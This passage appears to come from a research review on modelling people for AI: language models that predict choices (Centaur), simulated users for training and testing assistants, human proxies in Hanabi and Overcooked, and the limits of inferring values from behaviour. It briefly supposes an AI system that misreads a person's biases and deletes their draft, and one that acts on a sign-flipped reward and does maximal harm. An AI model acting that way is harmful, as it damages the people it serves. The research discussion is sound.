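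Language models can stand in for people in several ways, each with different requirements. A model that predicts a choice only has to get the person's next step right. A model that simulates a user has to keep up a believable conversation while an assistant is trained or tested. A language model can also be the person's partner, in which case it has to respond well to a person but doesn't have to resemble one.

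### Centaur

The largest attempt at prediction is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The experiments include memory tests, gambling decisions and games in which people learn which slot machine pays best. They rewrote each session as text, giving the instructions and then what the person saw, chose and received at each step.

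Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. It keeps Llama's original weights fixed and adds a small set of trained weights, equal to 0.15% of the original ones. Training them took about five days on one graphics processor. The training counted only errors in predicting people's choices and ignored the surrounding text. Centaur is therefore a behaviour-cloned policy whose state is a written history of the experiment.

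The table gives the cross-entropy of each model's predictions (lower is better), the measure Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
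| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the specialised models, because psychologists usually fit such models to one person's choices and then predict more choices by the same person.

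Some of the new tasks were closer to the training data than others. The training data had no slot-machine games with exactly three options, but it had games with two and with more than three. The logic questions differed more from the training data, and Centaur scored poorly on them. If every question had the law school test's usual five answer choices, giving each choice equal probability would score log 5, or about 1.61. In that case, Centaur's lead over Llama may come mostly from making fewer confident mistakes. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur did well in six other unfamiliar settings, including moral decisions and economic games.

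### Predicting a person and behaving like one

A training partner has to act on its own, which is harder than predicting one step at a time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap halfway through the game. A model that expects a person to repeat their last choice will be right on most steps. But when the same model plays the game itself, it tends to stay with its first machine long after the swap.

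Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted an artificial learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play was closer to the learner's. These comparisons used an artificial learner rather than recorded people, although people do usually switch within several steps. Centaur also made far more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that was absent from its training data, where players must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning.

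The two research groups disagree about Centaur's behavior in another game, where people choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had already tested Centaur playing this game on its own choices. It averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left, and that its choices didn't improve over the game as people's did. The groups measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict, since a simulated player can earn a human-like total without making human-like choices.

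This is the same distribution shift that made the cloned cooks in Overcooked walk into each other. During prediction, the model receives the person's real history, which keeps correcting it and reveals that person's habits. When the model acts alone, it has only its own earlier choices to go on.

### What Centaur's predictions rely on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text given to Centaur in the four tasks it predicted best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks. When they left only the list of past choices, it beat them in two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did.

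They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task. Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that overfitting may go unnoticed if the training and test data contain the same shortcuts.

The order to answer "J" is weak evidence for this. The text after it showed people making other choices, so a good predictor of those people should have ignored the order. Removing the instructions is a better test, but a person's earlier choices and rewards are still good predictors of what they will do next, and Centaur's predictions did get worse in every altered version. A shortcut such as "people tend to repeat themselves" is useful to an agent that needs to anticipate its partner, but it fails in tasks where people don't, and the card-sorting test may be one.

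Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) question whether good predictions bring psychologists closer to such a theory. A human model used for coordination doesn't need one. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold.

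But some of the criticism matters for coordination. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a news report by O'Grady (2025), it recalled too many digits and responded faster than any person could. An agent trained with such a partner might count on a person to remember things they had forgotten. All these tests used a model from 2024, so they don't show how well the same method would work with a newer one.

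### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Developers usually train an assistant by rating each reply on its own. This favours a complete answer over a question, even when the request is vague. In Wu, Galley and colleagues' *CollabLLM* (2025), a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words without asking whether the user wants that, and the final program is wrong. The CollabLLM assistant asks about these choices first and produces a correct program.

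To reward such questions, Wu and colleagues score a reply m by the conversation it leads to:

score(m) = E[ R(conversation so far, m, later turns | g) ]

Here g is the user's goal, and the average is over ways the conversation might continue. To estimate it, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to play a user with that goal and let it talk to the assistant for a few more turns. The reward R for the resulting conversation is roughly

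task success − min(c · length, 1) + interactivity

where c sets the cost of making the user read and write more text, and a language model rates the interactivity. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computing cost. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to prefer replies with higher scores.

The method resembles behaviour-cloning play, except that the assistant's partner is a language model playing a user rather than a cloned cook. It carries the same risk, because the assistant learns what works with GPT-4o-mini, which may not work with people. In tests with simulated users, the best-performing versions scored on average 18.5% higher, in relative terms, than a model that had only been told to ask questions. The scores were low, and the share of correct maths answers, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

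Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and then rated the document. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated it "very good", compared with 39.3% for the original model. The reported 17.6% rise in satisfaction seems to be this difference in percentage points. Most people rated their document at least "good" with either model (91.4% with CollabLLM and 88.5% with the original). People also finished 10.4% faster with CollabLLM than with the original model, and 15.6% faster than with the one told to ask questions.

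So practice with an imperfect simulated user can make an assistant more helpful to real users, at least with this kind of writing. But the assistant may also have learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, and in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. One participant complained about having to repeat information.

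### Why a good assistant makes an unrealistic user

Developers train assistants to be thorough, clear and cooperative, whereas users often type as little as they can. They reveal what they want a bit at a time, and leave when they have it or lose patience. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban et al., 2025) found that telling assistants to behave like a user did little to overcome this training. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation at the right point. When the assistant it was talking to claimed not to know the answer to a multiple-choice question, GPT-4o dropped the user's role and offered an answer in about 61% of cases.

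Naous and colleagues instead trained models to play the user. They used GPT-4o to summarise what each person was trying to do in about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned to predict each of the person's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the person had stopped. Starting from a base Llama 3 model worked better than starting from a version already trained as an assistant.

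On conversations from a different dataset, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best of the assistants measured. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so UserLM-8b was about as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among seven or eight possible next pieces of text. It also varied its opening messages about as much as people did, and kept to the user's role in 94% of the tests described above.

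On 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues call the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks. UserLM-8b passed on only about three quarters of the information in the tasks and often added its own demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a simulated user that did so too often would make the assistant look worse than it is.

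### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the missing comparison between language models and people. They used τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks in which a customer makes a request, such as changing a flight, and an AI agent has to update a database without breaking company policy. They had 451 people play the customers, then 31 language models. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

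The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks, so testing with simulated customers could make an agent's score about 14 percentage points too high. The simulated customers were easier to deal with. They gave more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

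Zhou and colleagues combine such measurements into an index from 0 to 100. If a behaviour occurs at rate M in the simulated users and H in people, its similarity is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

which gives GPT-4o about 48 for politeness. The index averages four groups of behaviours with two more scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its success with people and one for how closely the simulated users' ratings match theirs. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

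UserLM-8b scored only 62.0, below most of the ordinary assistants in the main comparison. It put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's trouble following complicated instructions rather than to its realism. This casts some doubt on GPT-4o's 57.4% score with UserLM-8b, though the tasks in that test were simpler.

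Models that were better in general did not reliably simulate users better, except within the GPT series. In a small trial, giving GPT-5-mini instructions based on the study's findings lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, because some behaviours became less human-like as others improved. The general-purpose models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave more like people.

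The 14-point gap also depends on what counts as success. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up exactly as expected. People rated about 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, compared with only about 67% of those that passed. Customers can't see every database error, so their judgement isn't always right, but the check clearly measures something different from what they notice.

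In an earlier comparison, tests with simulated customers overstated an agent's success with people on some tasks and understated it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, chosen by how often it succeeded with simulated customers. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people.

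Selection may partly explain the second result. The researchers ran each task five times with simulated customers, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth try, whoever the customer is. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way. The researchers also found that GPT-4o's success rate rose from 67% to 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. A difference that large could easily hide or reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulated users.

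Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank the same way. They also recommend improving a simulated user with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another, much as the 2019 Overcooked study did with its two cloned cooks.

### Language models as partners

In a fast game, a language model may take too long to choose each move. A cook in Overcooked acts several times a second, and the kitchen keeps changing while the model generates a reply. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) studies real-time teamwork in a cooking game. Dual process theory, from psychology, separates quick, habitual thinking from slow deliberation.

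The researchers recruited 71 people from a university, who played two games with each of four agents. People could tell the agents apart only by colour. After each game, they ranked the agents on teamwork and personal preference. Such rankings can show things that scores miss, as they did for the agents trained across many kitchens.

In this method, the agent describes its partner in words. In one case it inferred that the person was concentrating on preparing beef and passing it across the counter. Unlike the learned codes and clusters in the previous section, a written description can cover a role that never came up in training, and a developer can read it to see where the agent went wrong. But the description is only useful if it is accurate and arrives before the person changes tasks.

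Customer service and writing are easier settings for a language model because conversation allows more time and lets people say what they want. In the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the person knows the goal and the assistant does much of the work, so these also test language models as partners. The results show that such partnerships can be productive, but even a recent agent, GPT-5.2, failed more than a third of the τ-bench tasks with people, by the benchmark's own check.

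Success also depended on who the person was. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may handle both dialects better. A test with one standard simulated customer probably would not show whether they do.

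## How can anyone tell that an agent works well with people?

The direct way to test whether an agent works well with people is to have people play with it. These tests are slow and expensive, no other laboratory can repeat them exactly, and people differ a lot. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure how robust Overcooked agents were this way, and found it very hard to get a clear result without a huge sample. Most papers therefore use human proxies, which can play thousands of games at little cost and behave the same way in every laboratory.

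### How a good score can mislead

A proxy cloned from human games resembles the cloned partners that some agents train with. If both clones tend to freeze in the same corner, an agent can learn to exploit the freezing, and its score will drop when it plays with people who don't freeze.

Most proxies also behave in fixed ways, while people learn. In the 2019 Overcooked study, the proxy kept colliding with rigid agents that people learned to avoid, so these agents did worse with the proxy than with people. Simulated customers, by contrast, mostly make an agent look better than it is with people.

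Tests with real people can mislead too, because people make up for a poor partner and the team score doesn't show who did the work. One person can make about 11 soups alone in Cramped Room, so a team with an idle agent can still get a respectable score. People may also prefer one agent to another even when their scores are similar. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues that found this in Hanabi, where people preferred rule-based agents to ones trained by reinforcement learning.

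### A shared set of proxies for Hanabi

Nobody can compare results when each research group builds its own proxy. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers a common test with four proxies built from games on the platform hanab.live, two from 101,096 two-player games and two from 46,525 three-player games. The players in these games follow a published collection of conventions.

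The researchers first cloned policies with a memory of the game so far, so they could react to a partner's earlier actions. These clones often lost all their lives when playing with copies of themselves. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. Further training through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone, cut the rate of zero scores to well under 1% for all four.

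Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the improved proxies still played like people:

- A three-player clone scored 7.2 on average with two copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies, so the proxies evidently still understood its conventions. An agent trained without the penalty scored only 6.9 with two proxies.
- The proxies predicted 63% of moves in unseen two-player games, compared with 67% for the clones. In three-player games, the figures were 44% and 51%.
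- The two-player proxies gave a hint in 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people.
- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, 88% of the moves followed the conventions.

All these checks rely on recorded games between people, or on clones of those games. They don't show whether a proxy responds to a strange partner as a person would, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need to play with real people. The two-player training games also averaged 23 points out of 25, so the proxies represent successful teams more than beginners.

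Averages can also hide the loss of rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the challenge's two-player games. It learned the most common convention, playing a card straight after a colour hint touches it. But when a colour hint pointed to a different card, the clone did no better than the literal content of the hints predicts. This situation is rare, but it accounts for most of people's advantage over AI agents. A clone trained in the same way on the same amount of data from an AI agent's games kept most of that agent's conventions. The human clone probably lost the rarer convention because it had so few examples of it. The challenge's own two-player proxies learned from nearly 60 times as many games, so they may have kept it, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't test them.

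### The first results

To stop developers from tuning their agents to the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the games private. They released 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key that allows, for each number of players, a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The result goes on a public leaderboard. In an optional second part, agents predict people's moves in unseen games.

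The table gives the average scores at the challenge's launch in 2025. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on human moves in two-player games, and lower is better. The last two rows give results obtained using the full private dataset, for reference.

| Agent | Two-player score | Three-player score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 21.0 | – | 1.33 |
| Behaviour-cloning play | 19.4 | 11.9 | 10.82 |
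| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 | 7.81 |
| Human-regularised self-play | 12.8 | 14.0 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 14.4 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| Human proxies with one another | 22.8 | 20.9 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour-cloning play, full dataset | 22.6 | 18.8 | 5.00 |

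Off-belief learning did best with two players despite using no human data. Fukushima and Puphal's analysis suggests one reason. At higher levels of off-belief learning, the agents increasingly treat a colour hint as a sign that a card is playable, as people on this platform do. The method might do less well with a community whose conventions are further from what the rules suggest.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi and played only 100 games. In at least half of its two-player games, the team lost all its lives. Its three-player scores were the highest of any entry, but off-belief learning had no three-player version to compare it with. Newer language models may do much better.

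The last row shows how hard it is to rule out exploitation. The agent in that row learned to play with a clone trained on the same data as the proxies, and in two-player games it scored almost as well with the proxies as they did with one another. Yet its prediction error was 5.00, worse than the 3.0 it would get by guessing evenly among the game's 20 actions. Playing differently from people isn't necessarily a fault, since several moves may be equally good, and confident wrong guesses raise the error sharply. But the agent may also have learned to use quirks that the proxies share with the clone, and more games with the proxies can't show which explanation is right.

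### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions?

How well a test measures coordination also depends on the task. Gessler and colleagues concluded from their experiment with more varied starting states that the original Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, because most failures there come from states an agent didn't encounter in training.

A game illustrates the distinction. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right without sharing any convention with Alice, but pairs trained by self-play get used to particular buttons, so Bob fails when a new Alice presses a different one. When Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he was right with every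 partner.

If the original kitchens mostly pose this kind of problem, a method that does well there may have taught the agent to handle unfamiliar states without teaching it anything about conventions. The results with people are still valid, since a team that makes more soup is better whatever the reason. But they are weaker evidence of how well an agent would do in tasks where partners must agree on what a signal means. Fictitious co-play, for example, did well with people in Overcooked but scored only 14.0 with the Hanabi proxies, though that result comes from a single training run.

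OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where the main difficulty is missing information rather than unfamiliar states. Each player sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe varies, and only one player can see which soup to make. In the first type of kitchen, that player can give up a few points to press a button that reveals the recipe. In the second, the players find out only whether a delivered soup was right. In the third, the informed player has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

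The table gives average scores in the simpler version of each kitchen. Every row except the first is for agents from separate training runs playing together. Mistakes can make a score negative.

| Training method | Recipe button | Delivery feedback | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with own copy | 154 | 145 | 172 |
| Self-play | −55 | −81 | 36 |
| Self-play with wider starts | −17 | −55 | 112 |
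| Other-Play | 4 | −3 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 46 | 6 | 1 |

Wider starts helped a lot only in the demonstration kitchen, and no method came close to the scores in the first row. The kitchen with delivery feedback is especially hard because no fixed policy works with every partner, so the players must agree on signals during the game. Gessler and colleagues tested only AI partners here. A human partner might make coordination easier by looking for an obvious signal, or harder by expecting the agent to understand one.

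### Looking for rare failures

An average score can hide a failure that happens once in a thousand games, which matters if a million people use the agent. Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where programmers list unusual inputs and check that the program handles each one correctly. Each of their tests puts an agent in a situation where the right response is obvious and checks whether it responds that way within a time limit.

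Some tests use an unusual state, such as a finished soup sitting on a counter, which the agent should deliver. Others use an awkward partner, such as one who blocks the onion dispenser when there is a spare onion on the counter. A third group is meant to require memory. If the partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, the agent should notice and take over their jobs. The researchers wrote several variations of each test because small, irrelevant changes can alter what a learned agent does.

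None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planner passed 86% of the tests with unusual states and 95% of those with awkward partners, so the tests aren't unreasonably hard. It also passed 75% of the memory tests despite having almost no memory, which suggests that many of those tests don't require memory. The tests cover only situations that their designers thought of, so even an agent with a perfect score could fail in others.

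*ZSC-Eval* (2023) is a toolkit that generates test partners automatically. It trains candidates with rewards for particular behaviours, much as hidden-utility self-play does for training partners, and selects a set whose best responses differ. This avoids wasting tests on partners that look different but call for the same play. It then measures how close an agent comes to the best response for each partner, because a score of 60 is good if the best possible score with that partner is 65 but poor if it is 200. *ZSC-Eval* also reports an experiment with people that checks the toolkit against human evaluation.

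### What a convincing study would contain

The choice of comparison matters most. To show that an agent doesn't need human data, researchers have to compare it with behaviour-cloning play that was given a decent number of recordings and equal training time. Several recent studies didn't do this. Scores would also be easier to interpret alongside those of two people playing together, as a measure of good teamwork, and those of a person paired with an agent that stands still, as a measure of what the person can do alone. Researchers should also test agents from several training runs of each method, since a single run may be unusually good or bad.

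Each person should play with every kind of partner, so that differences between people don't distort the comparison, and shouldn't know which partner is which. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study in which 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The study used four orders, with the human partner either first or last. If equal numbers of people get each order, each kind of partner comes second on average, and steady improvement with practice doesn't favour any of them. Longer series of games would show how well people learn to work with each agent.

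Besides the team score and people's ratings, a study should measure what the agent contributes. Fukushima and colleagues do this for Hanabi by examining which cards people play. In recorded games with three AI agents, people took similar risks with each: based only on the literal meaning of the hints, their plays had a 38% to 41% chance of failing. With the agent that chose hints without reasoning about intent, 34% of people's plays actually failed. With one of the two agents that did reason about intent, only 14% failed. That agent's hints evidently gave people much more information, or at least steered them towards safer cards.

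In the same data, two people made 53% of the human plays, so an analysis that counts every play equally mainly describes those two. Researchers should treat the person as the unit of analysis. They should also set in advance the rules for excluding games, since these rules can determine whether a result is significant, as they did in the 2019 Overcooked study.

The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. With 56 volunteers, the 2.6-point gap between piKL3 and the human experts in Hanabi was only about 1.4 standard errors. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level if that difference is about 2.8 standard errors. For a 2.6-point difference, that takes four times as many people, or about 224. If scores vary as much in a comparison of two agents, detecting a half-point difference takes about 6,000 people,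 each playing one game with each agent.

These numbers would be lower if each person played several games with each agent. Researchers can also use proxies to choose which agents to test with people, as long as they include one or two that scored badly with the proxies, to check whether those agents also do badly with people.

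## Can people's values be learned from what they do?

In Overcooked and Hanabi, an agent knows what its partner is trying to achieve because the rules define the score. Few tasks outside games have a defined score. Someone who asks an AI system to redesign their kitchen could hardly write down everything they care about, so researchers try to estimate it from the person's choices. They call this reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the choices form a sequence.

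### Running a human model backwards

The Boltzmann-rational model starts with what a person wants and predicts what they will do. Reward inference uses the same kind of model in the other direction. By Bayes' rule,

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) · P(reward)

P(reward) is how plausible a reward seemed before anyone saw the person act. P(actions | reward) is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with that reward would have acted this way.

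Suppose someone picks X over Y 80% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, the odds of picking X are exp(β(v_X − v_Y)), where v_X and v_Y are what the two options are worth to that person. The odds here are 4 to 1, so

v_X − v_Y = ln 4 / β

With β = 1, X is worth about 1.39 more than Y. With β = 4, which describes a more reliable chooser, the gap is only about 0.35. With β = −1, the person tends to pick the worse option, so Y is worth about 1.39 more than X. A negative β is implausible, but the choices alone don't rule it out.

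Using the wrong positive β doesn't change the ranking of options if the person is equally reliable everywhere, because all the inferred values grow or shrink by the same factor. But people take more care over some choices than others. Suppose someone chooses clothes carefully (β = 4) and food carelessly (β = 1), and picks the better clothes 90% of the time and the better food 80% of the time. Getting the better clothes is then worth 0.55 to them, and getting the better food is worth 1.39. A model that used β = 1 for both choices would give 2.20 for the clothes, so an assistant that relied on it and could improve only one of the two would improve the clothes, even though the person would gain more from better food.

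Shah told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had come to see the Boltzmann model as a fairly reasonable choice. But the model treats mistakes as random, so if a person makes the same mistake every time, anyone using the model to infer that person's values will tend to conclude that the person wanted the result.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that assumes people make only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the model assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may imply that they enjoy writing through the night,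 and an AI system using the model might delete the draft so that they can write it again.

### Goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

Could an observer work out the person's goals and biases together, from enough behaviour? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair that satisfies

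p(R) = π

Take a cook who always walks clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen. At least three pairs fit:

- The cook doesn't care about anything, and the planner produces clockwise walking whatever the reward is.
- Every clockwise step is worth 1, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Every clockwise step is worth −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

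The same constructions work for any policy, however complicated. The pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation can't show which one is correct. Any reward fits the person's behavior, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. With a few extra lines, a program that produces the person's true planner and reward can run the planner on the reward to get π, then produce a pair in which the person cares about nothing and always follows π. This false explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. The same construction works from any pair that fits, including the shortest, so the false explanation is also close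 to the shortest one possible.

The same is true if the program flips the sign of the reward and makes the planner flip it back. This explanation is about as simple as the true one, but it gets the person's values exactly backwards, so an agent that acted on it would do as much harm as it could.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these extra lines are short. Someone could invent a language where the true pair has the shortest program, but they would need to know the true pair first.

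Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true pair is probably much more complex than the false ones. It has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so describing someone's biases seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. This argument is a conjecture, but the flipped-sign problem doesn't depend on it.

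Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An AI system would need some of these too. The theorem doesn't show how many, and a modest assumption might help a lot.

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose an AI system had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He thinks nobody knows how to work out even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants from that table. More accurate predictions don't help, since a perfect predictor only reproduces the person's behaviour, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs to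 identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

In games, the score provides this information. piKL3 could improve on its clone of human Hanabi players because it could calculate which moves led to more points. Christiano gives the example of designing a city, for which nobody has such a score. He accepts that reward inference can work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. For broader decisions, he suspects cognitive science may eventually show that what a person wants isn't well defined. One reader of the post suggested that in that case an AI system could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfied their preferences less well.

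### Adding assumptions and evidence

An observer who assumes that people usually act close to optimally can rule out the explanation with the flipped sign, because the person in that explanation always does the worst thing possible. The observer can then look for small departures from optimal behaviour.

Another option is to learn people's biases from tasks where the observer already knows what they want, then account for those biases when inferring what they want in other tasks. Filan suggested to Shah that experimenters could create such tasks by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, which isn't generally true of money. But this assumes that people treat probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases an observer might want to learn.

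*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work showing that observing behaviour in several environments can narrow down the possible rewards. However, that work assumes a particular planner, so it doesn't resolve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

Failed attempts can be evidence of what people want if the model of the human includes how people fail. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planning a little, acting and then planning again. An observer with this model can infer someone's goal even if they never reach it.

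A bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality*, someone stands near a hole and can go for either of two rewards, whose sizes an observer doesn't know. A rational person walks away from the hole however large the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger, but only if the observer knows that the person is optimistic.

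### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases without being told what those biases were. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. Some planned optimally. Others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to temptation, planned a detour to avoid it, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a version that acted partly at random, for 12 types in all.

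The researchers used a network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward and predicts how the person will move. They could fit the person's behaviour by adjusting the network alone, the reward alone, or both together. They assumed that each person plans the same way in every grid.

In one version, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, without any known rewards from the person, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

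They measured success by planning optimally with the inferred reward and calculating what fraction of the best possible true reward the plan earned. The table also shows how often each method predicted the optimal planner's moves in new grids with the same rewards but walls in different places. Even an excellent model can have low accuracy on this test, because several moves are often equally good.

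| Human model | Reward earned, all 12 types | Reward earned, optimal type | Moves predicted, optimal type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
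| Exact planner, no learning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but it needed one of the two assumptions, as the impossibility argument would suggest. A network that began with neither earned almost no reward.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe their findings as mixed. When the person planned optimally, the exact planning algorithm earned 98.1%, so they conclude that replacing it with an approximate network loses more than learning the biases gains. But the exact algorithm's advantage depends on its assumptions fitting the person. It earned only 8.7% with the partly random version of the same person, and less on average than the networks that learned.

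The experiment involved no real people. It also depended on each person planning the same way everywhere, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Good predictions without the right goals

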